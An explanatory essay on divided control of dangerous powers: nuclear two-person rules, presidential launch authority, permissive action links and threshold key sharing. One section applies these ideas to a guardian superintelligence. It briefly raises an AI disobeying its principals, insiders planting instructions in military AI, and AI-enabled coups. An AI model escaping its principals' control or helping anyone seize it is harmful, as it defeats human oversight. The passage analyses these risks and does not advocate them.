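# Two-person rules, permissive action links and threshold custody: how well divided control resists insiders, and whether it could govern a superintelligence

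## The problem of dividing control over a dangerous power

Divided control is any arrangement under which no one person can use a dangerous power alone. In nuclear forces, two officers must turn keys together before a missile will launch, and some warheads will not arm until someone enters a code that the local crew does not have. People who look after important cryptographic keys split each key among several holders, who must combine their parts before it works. These arrangements exist because a power that could do great harm needs guarding, and whoever guards it is well placed to misuse it.

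In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards to watch one another could increase the danger at nuclear sites. Many experts had urged the United States to add guards at its sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sagan worried that each new guard might be working for the attackers, and that a single traitor in the right place could undo the work of all the others, which engineers call a common-mode error. He also expected some guards to become less careful because they relied on their colleagues, and some organizations to take more risks because they felt safer.

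Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that adding guards can also improve security. Against three attackers, one traitor among five guards would put the force in serious trouble, but one among twenty should make little difference. A very small force may not even have enough people to post two at every critical point. Bunn also showed how much Sagan's curves depended on their assumptions. If each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, a force of six is worthless, but if each new guard multiplies it by 0.85 instead, the force never becomes worthless. No public data showed which assumption was more accurate. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a generic guard force and found that common-mode error can make added guards reduce security. This establishes that the mechanism is coherent, but not how often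 real forces suffer from it.

Both sides of this exchange can accept that more guards help to the extent that they are unlikely to fail together. A common-cause failure is a single event or influence that corrupts or disables several guards at once, such as a bribe large enough for two, a commander they all obey, or a forged order that convinces everyone who reads it.

### Insiders

An insider is someone with authorized access who misuses it, whether by choice, under threat or because someone has deceived them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes nuclear security guidance for states, uses a broader definition. Its *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) includes anyone with authorized access who *could* commit or assist a malicious act, and says operators should consider contractors, inspectors and first responders as well as staff. Such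 people may have access to the site, authority over other employees, or knowledge of how the protections work, and one of these can be enough. The IAEA gives the example of a headquarters manager who can rarely enter a facility but can issue a counterfeit delivery order to an outside location.

The simplest threat is an insider who acts alone, for reasons such as money, ideology or revenge, and a rule that requires a second person is designed to stop this. Collusion is harder to stop. An insider can defeat a two-key rule by recruiting the other keyholder, but not by conspiring with an outsider, since that still leaves the insider with only one key. The IAEA also describes passive accomplices, who supply information and would probably withdraw if discovery looked likely. They are presumably easier to recruit than people willing to turn a key.

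Coercion turns an honest person into an insider through blackmail or threats. Background checks are of limited help because they look for signs of bad character or motive, and the victim may have shown neither. A deceived insider needs no bad motive. The IAEA's "unwitting insider", for example, opens a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source, which gives an adversary a way in. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, goes further in *Defining Insider Threats* and also counts harm caused by complacency. Deception is perhaps the most awkward of the four for divided control, because one convincing lie can persuade both keyholders to act at once, each believing that they are doing their duty.

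### Authority, ability and the always/never dilemma

The IAEA's manager with the counterfeit order could command something he could not do himself. This gap between authority, the legal right to order an act, and ability, the practical power to carry it out, recurs throughout the subject. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, surveyed the nine nuclear-armed states and concluded that most of them, if not all, place the legal authority to order a nuclear strike much higher in the chain of command than the ability to launch one. A head of government may order a strike without being able to fire anything, while the launch crews who handle the weapons have no right to decide on their use. Nuclear command uses separate codes for authority and ability. An authenticating code certifies that an order comes from a person entitled to give it, and an enabling code unlocks the missile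 or the warhead.

Lewis and Tertrais point out that the two-person rule divides the practical ability to use nuclear weapons among several people. This makes it less likely that anyone will use them without an order from the proper authority. The rule offers much less protection if that authority gives a terrible order.

Designers also cannot keep adding obstacles until misuse becomes impossible, because a power that nobody can use may be worthless or even dangerous to its owner. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, named this the "always/never" dilemma. Feaver (2017), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, told a US Senate committee that deterrence requires high assurance that the country can always present a credible threat to strike, even after a devastating attack. Otherwise an enemy has reason to strike first and early in a crisis. But one unauthorized or accidental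 detonation could start a catastrophic war, so the country needs equal assurance that no such detonation will ever happen. Measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. For example, if leaders give commanders in the field both the means and the advance permission to fire, an enemy gains little by destroying the capital, but a confused or disloyal commander can start a nuclear war. Feaver saw no permanent solution and said that each generation has to adjust the balance as threats and technology change.

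Negative control is assurance that nobody uses nuclear weapons without a valid order, and positive control is assurance that they always work when someone gives one. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, cautions that writers have used these terms with several meanings. He also separates two failures of negative control. Accidental use comes from sloppy handling or faulty design. Unauthorized use is deliberate, but the person responsible need not be a traitor, so screening for disloyalty would miss some of the people who might do it. Arceneaux describes both an officer who subverts the chain of command for private ends and a field commander who fires in a crisis because he thinks it is the only way to avoid defeat.

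How much weight "always" deserves depends on the power being controlled. A nuclear force that cannot answer an attack invites one, so the requirement matters far more there than at a company, where failing to meet it might only delay a supplier's payment by a few days.

### One lock or two

Suppose a safe has one lock, and one person holds the only key. A dishonest keyholder could steal the contents, and nobody could reach them if the key were lost. If a second lock is added and someone else holds its key, both people must be present to open the safe, so neither can steal alone. But the safe now stays shut if either key is lost, or if either keyholder falls ill or refuses to come. A third lock would make theft harder still, but it would also increase the risk of lock-out, the loss of the power to act because too few keyholders remain.

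Making spare keys has the opposite effect. If two people each hold a key to the same lock, they can still open the safe if one key is lost, but either person can rob it alone.

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a scholarly society of cryptographers, ran into this problem in its own election. Schneier (2025) recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that three trustees each held part of the key material, and the software required all three parts to decrypt the result so that no two trustees could collude to read votes or settle the outcome. One trustee irretrievably lost his part, so the society could not recover the tally and had to void the election. For the repeat election, it let any two of the three trustees decrypt the votes, which protects against one lost key but no longer prevents two trustees from colluding.

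The new rule is a threshold rule, or k of n, in which any k of the n keyholders can act together and any smaller number can do nothing. The one-lock safe is one of one, the two-lock safe is two of two, and the repeated election was two of three. In *How to Share a Secret*, Adi Shamir (1979) illustrated the choice with a company that signs its checks digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the signing key is convenient but makes misuse easy. Requiring all of them to take part in every signature is safe but inconvenient, and it lets any one of them paralyze the firm. Companies therefore settle for something in between, such as any three signatures. The choice of k and n determines how many keyholders it takes to act and how many it takes to block action, and the sensible choice depends on how likely keyholders are to conspire and how likely they are to lose their keys.

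### Procedures, devices and cryptography

A threshold has to be enforced. The oldest way to do this is by procedure, which consists of written instructions, witnesses, inspections and penalties. The IAEA lists the two-person rule among such administrative measures, alongside confidentiality rules and unannounced checks. Procedures are cheap and easy to change. They work as long as people follow them and the second person watches closely enough to recognize a wrong act and is willing to object.

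Devices add a physical barrier. If a safe has two locks and neither guard has the other's key, neither can open it alone, even if both have stopped caring about the rules. A permissive action link, a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon, prevents a crew that has the weapon but not the code from using it. Security then depends on whether whoever manages the codes can be trusted.

Ordinary locks can also enforce a threshold, but they are practical only for small groups. To require two of three people, a safe needs three locks, and each person carries keys to a different pair. No one can open all three locks alone, but any two people can. Shamir quotes a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more are present. Every possible group of five must lack the key to at least one lock, and the smallest solution takes 462 locks, with 252 keys for each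 scientist. Shamir's cryptographic method removes this limit by splitting a secret into one short share per person. Fewer than the chosen number of shares reveal nothing about the secret.

Feaver's experience of nuclear command suggests that the strength of these barriers depends more on rules and people than on technology. He divides a control system into hardware (the locks), software (the rules about who holds the codes and who may send them out) and "wetware" (the people, and the relations between soldiers and civilians), and he holds that software trumps hardware and wetware trumps both. He told the senators that official reviews had found problems with rules and people more often than faulty equipment. He also describes a "paradox of control": the more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, even to the point of preventing them from doing their jobs, the more reason the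 subordinates have to invent work-arounds that their superiors do not know about or do not fully understand. Cryptography seems just as exposed to such work-arounds as a mechanical lock. Keyholders who find it tiresome to assemble may leave their shares with one colleague, who could then reconstruct the secret alone.

### A guardian superintelligence and its principals

The same difficulty would arise with a power that does not yet exist. Some writers on catastrophic risk have proposed a guardian superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with lasting responsibility for protecting humanity from dangers that people could not avert themselves. In 2011 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more modest version, an "AI Nanny" that would temporarily hold back runaway technological change to give people time to decide what future they wanted. Such a machine might disobey, but even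 if it obeyed faithfully, its principals, the people or bodies whose instructions it is meant to follow, would control everything it could do, and it would be only as safe as they are. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, similarly argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the raw power it confers, whether or not a system ever goes rogue. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, begin with James Madison's observation that those who frame a government must first enable it to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. An obedient guardian would do nothing to make its principals control themselves.

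Anyone who gains control of an AI's principals also gains control of the AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways people might take over the AI systems that run a military, including political subversion, instructions planted by insiders, and a "self-coup" by leaders already in office. A takeover would also require fewer accomplices than it does now. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI systems loyal to one person would remove that dependence, whether or not engineers solve the problem of making AI do what its makers intend. That dependence is a form of divided control that most societies have without anyone having designed it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly cautions that concentrated power does not lead to disaster by itself; a full argument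 must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. For a guardian AI, those means would include any locks, rules and rival keyholders that limited its principals' ability to command it.

### Three tests

Any system of divided control, whether it protects a warhead, a signing key or the right to instruct an AI, should resist both a single insider and collusion among several. It should hold when any one keyholder, including the most senior, is corrupt, frightened or fooled. Resistance to collusion depends more on the keyholders' independence than on their number, since five people who owe their posts to the same patron may behave as one.

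Divided control also has to last. Keyholders die, retire and lose their keys. Their successors may never have seen the danger that justified the precautions, and may be tempted to skip a check that has found nothing wrong for twenty years. Codes and ciphers also become less secure over time. Whoever maintains the arrangement has to replace people and equipment repeatedly, and each replacement gives somebody the chance to choose the next keyholders.

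## The two-person rule in nuclear forces, and the single person above it

Banks and carriers divided control over valuables long before nuclear weapons existed. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history for Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design American nuclear weapons, describes a clear example from 1855. A railway company that carried gold from London toward Paris used safes with two locks and kept the keys off the train, so that nobody could open a safe on the way. The locks worked as designed, but thieves got in because the company was careless with the keys. A railway employee gave them a wax impression of one key, and their leader made an impression of the other, which he found in an unlocked cupboard.

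American safe-deposit companies later made the idea standard practice, largely because they feared lawsuits. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants often handled both keys to a box while the customer was out of sight. It advised companies never to keep a key to a box they had rented out, and to open and close the vault only with two people present. By 1914 one company was telling the Illinois courts that its boxes opened only when the customer and the company each used a key or combination.

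It is unclear how the practice passed from banks to nuclear forces. Pedersen suggests that other industries copied the banks, which is plausible but undocumented. Pedersen found no military document on the practice from before June 1962, when President Kennedy signed a memorandum on locks for nuclear weapons. In an attachment, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, asked for protection against a lone psychotic individual, American or allied troops who might fire without orders in a crisis, and any group or foreign power that seized a weapon.

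He asks three questions about any two-person arrangement: what threatens the asset, how the safeguards counter that threat, and how the organization knows that the people with access are protecting the asset. A 2004 robbery in Belfast shows why the question about the threat has to come first. Criminals held relatives of two Northern Bank officials hostage, and the officials, who both had keys to the vault, let them in to take £26.5 million. Requiring two keys protects well against one dishonest employee, but it gave no protection here because the robbers had found out who held both.

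### Two people who can catch each other

The two-person rule in nuclear forces is meant to ensure that no individual acting alone can carry out an incorrect or unauthorized procedure on a nuclear weapon or a critical part of one, according to a US Air Force statement quoted in *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein 2018). The Air Force therefore marks out "no-lone zones", which nobody may enter without a second authorized person. According to Pedersen, both people must be certified under a reliability program, trained in nuclear safety and security, familiar with the task, and formally assigned to it. Each must also be able to detect quickly when the other does something wrong or unlawful.

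The last requirement matters most, because a guard who does not understand the work can watch a colleague sabotage a warhead and notice nothing wrong. Pedersen did not find this requirement in a 1979 report for the Navy, which only listed a two-man rule among other security measures. It appears in later Air Force instructions, and he regards this as a major development. The requirement makes the rule more expensive, since the second person has to be nearly as well trained as the first.

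The Personnel Reliability Program governs who may do such work. Wellerstein's *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (2017) lists some of its elements: a candidate must be fully qualified and have a medical evaluation, an official must verify the candidate's reliability before assignment, and evaluation continues for as long as the person holds the job. Commanders can remove anyone who no longer meets the standard, for reasons including drug abuse, drinking and poor mental health. Defense Department figures for 1975 to 1990 put permanent removals at roughly 3 to 5 percent of participants a year, with about 5,100 of some 120,000 people removed in 1975 and about 2,000 of 66,500 in 1990.

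Each removal is a success for the program, but the person removed had already passed the initial screening, and some of these people had presumably worked around weapons while unfit to do so. The figures are therefore a good reason to require a second person. That reason is weaker if both members of a pair come from the same unit and share the same bad habits, as some missile crews did when they cheated on their proficiency tests.

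### From the order to the launch

*Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes how crews would fire the Minuteman III, the long-range missile that the United States keeps in underground silos. Blair had served as a missile launch officer.

1. The Pentagon's command center sends a coded order to the launch crews. It includes an unlock code for the attack option that the president has chosen.
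2. The two officers on duty in an underground launch center open a safe and compare the codes inside with the ones they have just received. In public descriptions, the safe has two locks and each officer can open only one.
3. If the codes match, the officers treat the order as authentic. They enter the unlock code and the targeting instructions.
4. The officers turn their launch keys together, at stations too far apart for one person to operate both.

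Blair and colleagues estimate that arming, targeting and firing takes a crew between two and seven minutes.

Ten officers, two in each of five launch centers, control a squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew casts a "launch vote" by turning its keys, and two votes enable a launch, according to an Air Force photograph caption that Wellerstein reproduces. A launch therefore requires four people in two separate places to act. In threshold terms, this is a two-of-five rule in which each vote requires both officers in a crew.

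According to public accounts, any center can also send a command to stop a launch that it thinks another center has started without authorization. A single launch vote starts a timer, and if nobody cancels the vote, the missiles can launch when the timer runs out. This lets one surviving crew answer an attack that has destroyed the other four centers. It serves "always" at the expense of "never", because if the other centers were destroyed or cut off, two officers could do what normally takes four. They would still need the unlock code, which crews do not hold in peacetime.

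Submarines spread the task across more people. Pedersen describes the procedure as of 1987, when American submarine missiles lacked the coded locks used on other weapons. The crew announced the launch order to the whole vessel. Two teams of officers verified it, and neither included the captain, the weapons officer or the navigator. Crew members with no part in the launch sequence kept the keys and handed them over only after verification. A conspiracy would have needed many accomplices, and everyone else on board would have known something was happening. By 2020, according to Blair and colleagues, submarine crews also needed unlock codes from outside, and two senior officers had to retrieve a firing key from a safe. The whole process takes 15 to 20 minutes.

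Bombers allow the most time to reverse a decision to attack. In 1991 the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers on routine alert, so ground crews would first have to take the weapons out of storage and load them, following the two-person rule throughout. The aircrew would then have to authenticate an order to attack. Commanders could still recall a bomber, unlike a missile, during the hours before it reached its target.

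All these procedures are strongest before the first shot. Blair and colleagues warn that a president who ordered a limited strike might also send out a universal unlock code, which would let crews fire all their remaining weapons. The president could have sensible reasons to do this, such as fear of losing contact with the crews while fleeing Washington. But the crews would then hold both the keys and the codes, and the two-person rule would be almost the only barrier left. Withdrawing that access would require new codes and equipment at every base, which often takes a full day for land-based missiles and could take weeks for a submarine at sea. The danger would be greatest in the middle of a nuclear crisis, when tired and frightened crews might be cut off from their commanders.

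### The president decides alone

The two-person rule does not apply to the president, who under Air Force doctrine has sole authority to begin and end nuclear operations. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, dates the formal policy to 1948 and the practice to August 10, 1945. On that day, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his explicit approval. Truman wanted to take the decision away from the military. Giving it to a single civilian added restraint at the time, because the alternative was to leave it with commanders who might treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon.

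To order a strike, the president answers a challenge from a duty officer in the Pentagon by reading a response from a laminated card known as the biscuit. A correct response shows that the order comes from the president or a lawful successor, but not whether that person is sober, well informed or acting for a good reason. Everyone below the president either authenticates and transmits the order or carries it out. Wellerstein points out that the military takes reasonable care over the state of mind of people who handle nuclear weapons, but he can find no equivalent check on the person who decides whether to use them.

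For years many writers assumed that a president's nuclear order needed the cooperation of the secretary of defense, who could stop a mad order by refusing to pass it on. A 1974 Defense Department directive gave this view some support. It placed the secretary directly below the president in the chain of command and defined the two together as the "National Command Authorities". A primer by the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, also suggested that the secretary had a role in establishing that an order was legal.

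Blair told Wellerstein that this was a misreading. In his account, the directive's main purpose was to enable the national command centers to survive an attack, and it sent launch orders from the Pentagon's war room directly to the crews. The secretary was an adviser whom the president might or might not consult. Wellerstein wanted a document before accepting this, and found one in Air Force doctrine from 2015, under which the order goes from the president through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, to the commanders. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, told him plainly that the secretary was not in the chain.

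Blair seems to have been right. Wellerstein noted in 2019 that some of the relevant laws still place the secretary in the ordinary chain of command but let the president direct otherwise, and many of the procedures are classified. Even if the secretary normally takes part, the president can bypass that check at will, so it does not amount to a two-person rule.

### What happens if someone refuses

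The remaining hope is that someone in the chain of command would refuse. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that an order from the president was lawful, considered and sane. He was not satisfied with the answers and kept asking. The Air Force disqualified him from missile duty and eventually forced him out of the service. His case is well documented in a journal he kept at the time, an article in the record of congressional hearings in 1976, and an interview that Wellerstein helped conduct decades later.

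The Air Force faced a real problem. If every launch officer had to be convinced that the president was sane, an enemy could hope that enough of them would hesitate, and nobody would want junior officers making national policy. But Hering had asked what protected the country from a bad order at the top, and he lost his career for pressing the question. As his case shows, "reliability" in practice meant being willing to carry out a properly authenticated order, and the program's screening counted persistent doubt about the source of the order against an officer.

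The evidence about James Schlesinger, President Nixon's last secretary of defense, is much weaker. As Nixon's presidency collapsed in August 1974, Schlesinger reportedly told military leaders to check with him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before acting on unusual orders from the White House. In some accounts, he was referring specifically to nuclear orders. Schlesinger acknowledged that he had been watching for irregular commands, but no written instruction has been found. If he did tell officers to check first, he was requiring a second person's approval without any legal basis, and nobody knows whether they would have complied.

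On January 8, 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi telephoned General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask what would stop President Trump from ordering a nuclear strike. In sworn testimony to a Senate committee that September, Milley said he had told her that the president alone can order a launch but does not launch alone. He then reviewed the procedures with his staff and informed the acting secretary of defense. He denied trying to insert himself into the chain of command. *Peril* (2021), by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, reports that he also told officers in the Pentagon's command center to do nothing without involving him, and had each of them confirm it. Milley described a reminder of existing procedure, under which the chairman is expected to advise, but the book's account is closer to an improvised veto.

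Jim Mattis, Trump's first secretary of defense, also feared that Trump would order a surprise nuclear strike, according to a later book by Woodward covered in *Mattis feared Trump would order a surprise nuclear strike, book claims* (Shane, 2024). This source, too, is a journalist's account and not an official record.

Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. General John Hyten, then head of the command responsible for nuclear forces, said in 2017 that he would respond to one by offering the president alternatives (Insinna 2017, *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*). But a strike can be reckless without being clearly illegal. Officers would find it very hard to refuse an order on legal grounds if it came during a real crisis, would kill fewer people than the worst imaginable attack, and was chosen from a list of options that military lawyers had already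 reviewed. Wellerstein thinks officers would find some way around an "obviously bonkers" command, and worries more about ill-advised ones. He also concluded from testimony at a 2017 Senate hearing that the military seemed to have no formal procedure for dealing with a president who insisted.

The position has not become much clearer since. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, notes that American officers have a plain rule to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but no comparable rule for lawful orders that raise constitutional concerns. Rasmussen and Kwan (2026), in *Who Checks the President?*, argue that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public should check contentious policies, not the military. Their case is strong, because an army that picks which presidential orders to follow is itself a danger. But it means any dependable check on a nuclear order has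 to exist before the order reaches the military.

### A second vote at the top

Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, a political scientist and a law professor at Columbia University, proposed a modest version in 2017. Before the military carried out a first strike, the secretary of defense would have to certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal. Neither would have a vote on whether the strike was wise. The rule would not apply to retaliation for a nuclear attack.

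*HR 3564 “Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025”*, from the Office of Rep. Scott Peters, describes a similar bill in the House of Representatives. The bill would forbid a nuclear first strike unless the secretary of defense certified to congressional leaders that it was valid and legal, with exceptions for defending the country and its allies against nuclear attack. This would give the secretary the role that many people wrongly thought the office already had.

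The weakness of both plans is that the president appoints these officials and can dismiss them. If a secretary refused to certify, the president might fire the secretary within the hour and turn to an acting replacement. The delay and publicity could still be valuable, especially if the president was acting on impulse, but the officials may do little to restrain a determined president.

Congress is more independent. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would give it the second vote, most recently as the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*. According to Legilist's summary, the act would ban federal spending on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. An earlier version never got out of committee, according to *Sen Markey, Rep. Lieu Reintroduce Bill to Require Congressional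 Approval* (2019), from Lieu's office. PolicySoup's *S. 192 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists the current Senate bill as referred to the Foreign Relations Committee, with no further action.

Opponents of a second vote have three main replies. The most familiar is that if enemy missiles are on the way, a president may have only minutes to act before they destroy American weapons on the ground. This is a good argument against requiring a vote on retaliation, but a much weaker one against bills that cover only first strikes, where the United States chooses the moment. Blair and Perry argued that the country should plan to absorb an attack before responding, in which case even retaliation need not be so rushed.

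The exception for retaliation requires somebody to decide that an attack has begun, and the 2019 version of the Markey–Lieu bill left that judgment to the president. A president who was misled by a false alarm, or willing to lie about an attack, could therefore still act alone. It is hard to close this gap without slowing the response to a real attack.

The second reply is that a more complicated procedure could weaken deterrence. Wellerstein describes the worry that an enemy might exploit it, for instance by killing someone whose consent it required, or might bet that the people involved would fail to agree. Named deputies would help with the first danger. The second is harder to dismiss because the United States has long refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first to defend an ally from an overwhelming conventional attack, and that threat would be less believable if it depended on a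 vote in Congress. Supporters of the bills may accept that loss of credibility or even welcome it.

The third is constitutional. The president is commander in chief, and critics doubt that Congress can give a subordinate the power to block a military order. Markey and Lieu answer that only Congress can declare war and that a nuclear first strike is plainly an act of war. Peters's office argues more narrowly that the Constitution does not spell out the commander in chief's powers or how far Congress may shape their use, which leaves room for legislation. No court has decided the question. A president could avoid it by adopting a second vote voluntarily, but the next president could reverse that change just as easily. Markey and Lieu urged President Biden to change the policy before he left office, in a letter published by Sen. Edward Markey's office.

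Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the 2026 war with Iran had increased the risk of an indefensible decision by the president. In October more than 200 organizations asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Common Dreams, *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*, 2026). Meanwhile, Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, quoted Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that the Pentagon was increasing the president's nuclear options.

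The same war also tested the power of a vote in Congress. In June both chambers passed a resolution to end American involvement, by 215 to 208 in the House and 50 to 48 in the Senate. Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026) describes the measure as nonbinding, and *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026) notes that the fighting continued because the resolution lacked the force of law. Congress had to act to stop a war that was already under way. Under the Markey–Lieu bill, a strike would be illegal until Congress approved it, so a divided or slow Congress would block it by doing nothing. To become law, however, the bill would need either the signature of a president willing to give up the power or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

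## Permissive action links: locks inside the weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that guards against people who have a nuclear weapon in their hands but no right to use it. It does not restrain the person entitled to order a strike, as a second vote in Washington would. The United States began developing PALs around 1960 because it had placed many of its bombs and missiles in Europe, where foreign troops could reach them.

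### Token custody in Europe

American law required the United States to keep custody of its nuclear weapons until fighting began, but NATO relied on allied aircraft that could take off with American bombs at short notice. In late 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, inspected 15 weapons sites in eight countries. On a German runway they saw an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons and a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

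In September 1962 the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, met General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take command of NATO's forces. According to the transcript of their closed session (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962), Holifield considered the American role at such bases "just a token custody". He worried about spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt" in which rebellious officers seized the weapons. One base depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

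These fears had some basis in Turkey, where the army had overthrown the government in 1960. Records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that collects declassified documents, show that the committee's staff believed NATO's commander had twice come close to evacuating American weapons during the coup. He denied it and said that officers had merely carried out a routine review of their contingency plans. Even if he was right, a handful of American custodians could not have held off the Turkish army, however faithfully they followed the two-person rule.

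Agnew suggested an electronic lock whose code Americans would control. On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy adopted the idea in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM 160), which committed the United States to fitting locks on all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, for American as well as allied forces. Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, had estimated the cost of five programs. The smallest would have covered missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, for about $3 million. Kennedy chose the largest, at about $23 million, which Wiesner expected to take until August 1964.

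Wiesner thought that the available locks would probably stop a lone psychotic, and would deter troops from using their weapons without permission in a crisis. He was less hopeful that they would stop an organized group that stole a weapon and had time to work on it. Complete protection against such a group would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

He also offered commanders the option of giving the combination to any level of command, including the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer held it, the weapon would be as ready for use as it was without a lock. The lock would still hinder an allied pilot, but it would no longer restrain the American officer.

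### Codes, limited tries and tampering

The earliest locks were mechanical, with a three-digit combination. Some covered the socket for a plug needed to arm the weapon. Later versions had four digits, so that two people could each know half of the combination. This built a weak two-person rule into the lock. Someone who knew two of the digits had at most 100 combinations left to try, which would take about 17 minutes at ten seconds each.

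*US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005), an MIT student paper based on public sources, traces how the locks then developed. The main types in the public literature are:

| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock | 3 digits, later 4 | Blocks access to arming parts or circuits; two people can split the longer code |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; crews enter the code with a portable device and can try as often as they like |
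| Categories B and C | Up to 6 digits | Category B allows rekeying and entry from a cockpit; later versions limit wrong tries |
| Category D | 6 digits | Different codes for different groups of weapons; training codes; ways to disable the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to D, with a longer code |

Rekeying makes old codes useless, which helps if someone has copied one or if a former codeholder is no longer trustworthy. Group codes let commanders unlock some weapons without unlocking the rest. A training code lets a crew practice the whole procedure and get a realistic response from a weapon that stays locked.

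Limiting wrong tries can improve security more than adding digits. A thief with unlimited tries will eventually find any short code. If a lock with a six-digit code allowed ten tries, the thief would have one chance in 100,000 of guessing the code.

But a skilled thief could bypass the first PALs without guessing the code, because engineers had simply attached them to a weapon's wiring. Designers responded by burying the lock deep inside the weapon and sometimes giving it misleading markings. In 1961 engineers at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California stopped looking for an indestructible lock and set out to make the weapon useless if anyone interfered with the lock it had. By 1964 they had shown that this could work, and categories D and F use the method. Too many wrong codes, or an attempt to break through the protective skin, will disable the weapon until it goes back to the factory.

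This design deliberately accepts the risk of locking out authorized users to reduce the risk of misuse. A saboteur who cannot fire a weapon may now be able to ruin it by entering wrong codes. Theft also remains dangerous, because a thief could still remove the nuclear material and try to use it in another bomb.

By the 1980s, specialists believed that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate one of the newer weapons without the code. In 1976, Admiral Gerald Miller had told Congress only that PALs reduced the probability of an unauthorized detonation.

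PALs have to stop a person who is trying to set off the weapon, and are separate from the safety devices that keep fire, impact or stray electricity from setting it off by accident. In 1966 an American bomber carrying four bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

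Elliott describes the main safety devices in later weapons. "Strong links" keep electricity away from the detonators until the links receive a signal, usually of 24 steps, that an accident is unlikely to produce. "Weak links" are essential parts designed to fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the strong links fail. Sensors check that the weapon has gone through the acceleration or fall of a real flight.

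The computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) that the government does not classify the signal for a strong link. Publishing that signal does no harm because a strong link guards against accidents such as fire, but publishing a PAL code would defeat the purpose of the lock.

### What outsiders can only guess

The internal workings of PALs are secret. Bellovin, who never held a security clearance, pieced together what he could from libraries and declassified papers but concluded that he still knew nothing definite about how they work.

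Bellovin considered two main designs. In the first, the PAL controls switches on the path that carries high voltage to the detonators. Early models might have used rotors like those in Second World War cipher machines, and later ones a microprocessor. In the second, the weapon stores the timing of its firing sequence in encrypted form and cannot detonate properly until the right code decrypts that timing. Bellovin found no published evidence for encrypted timing and doubted it would work, because a modern bomb with only two detonation points has little timing to hide.

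A declassified 1961 memo describes a prototype close to the first design, in which a decoder buried in the weapon would interrupt the arming circuits until it received the correct signal. Whether current PALs still work this way is conjecture.

The place of PALs in the history of cryptography is also unclear. At a colloquium in the 1990s, a retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency (NSA) said that NSAM 160 had led the agency to invent public-key cryptography, in which one key encrypts a message and a different key decrypts it. Bellovin obtained the memorandum and found no mention of the idea. He also thought PAL codes were much too short for any known public-key system. He guessed that the need to prove who had sent an arming code might instead have led the agency to digital signatures.

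### Slow adoption and the crisis of 1974

American commanders strongly opposed the locks at first. According to Bellovin, they resented the suggestion that their troops could not be trusted and feared that a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. Lemnitzer told the Joint Committee that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. But he warned that communications would be tenuous in a nuclear war, and that if an explosion destroyed a headquarters, American troops might be left with weapons that did not work. He said a device introduced in a hurry could leave them "disarmed in effect".

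Holifield largely agreed. His committee had promoted the locks, but it thought Kennedy had gone too far by including weapons on American ships and others under sole American control. The committee saw allied soldiers as the danger and trusted American ones. Wiesner's list of threats, by contrast, included unauthorized use by American forces.

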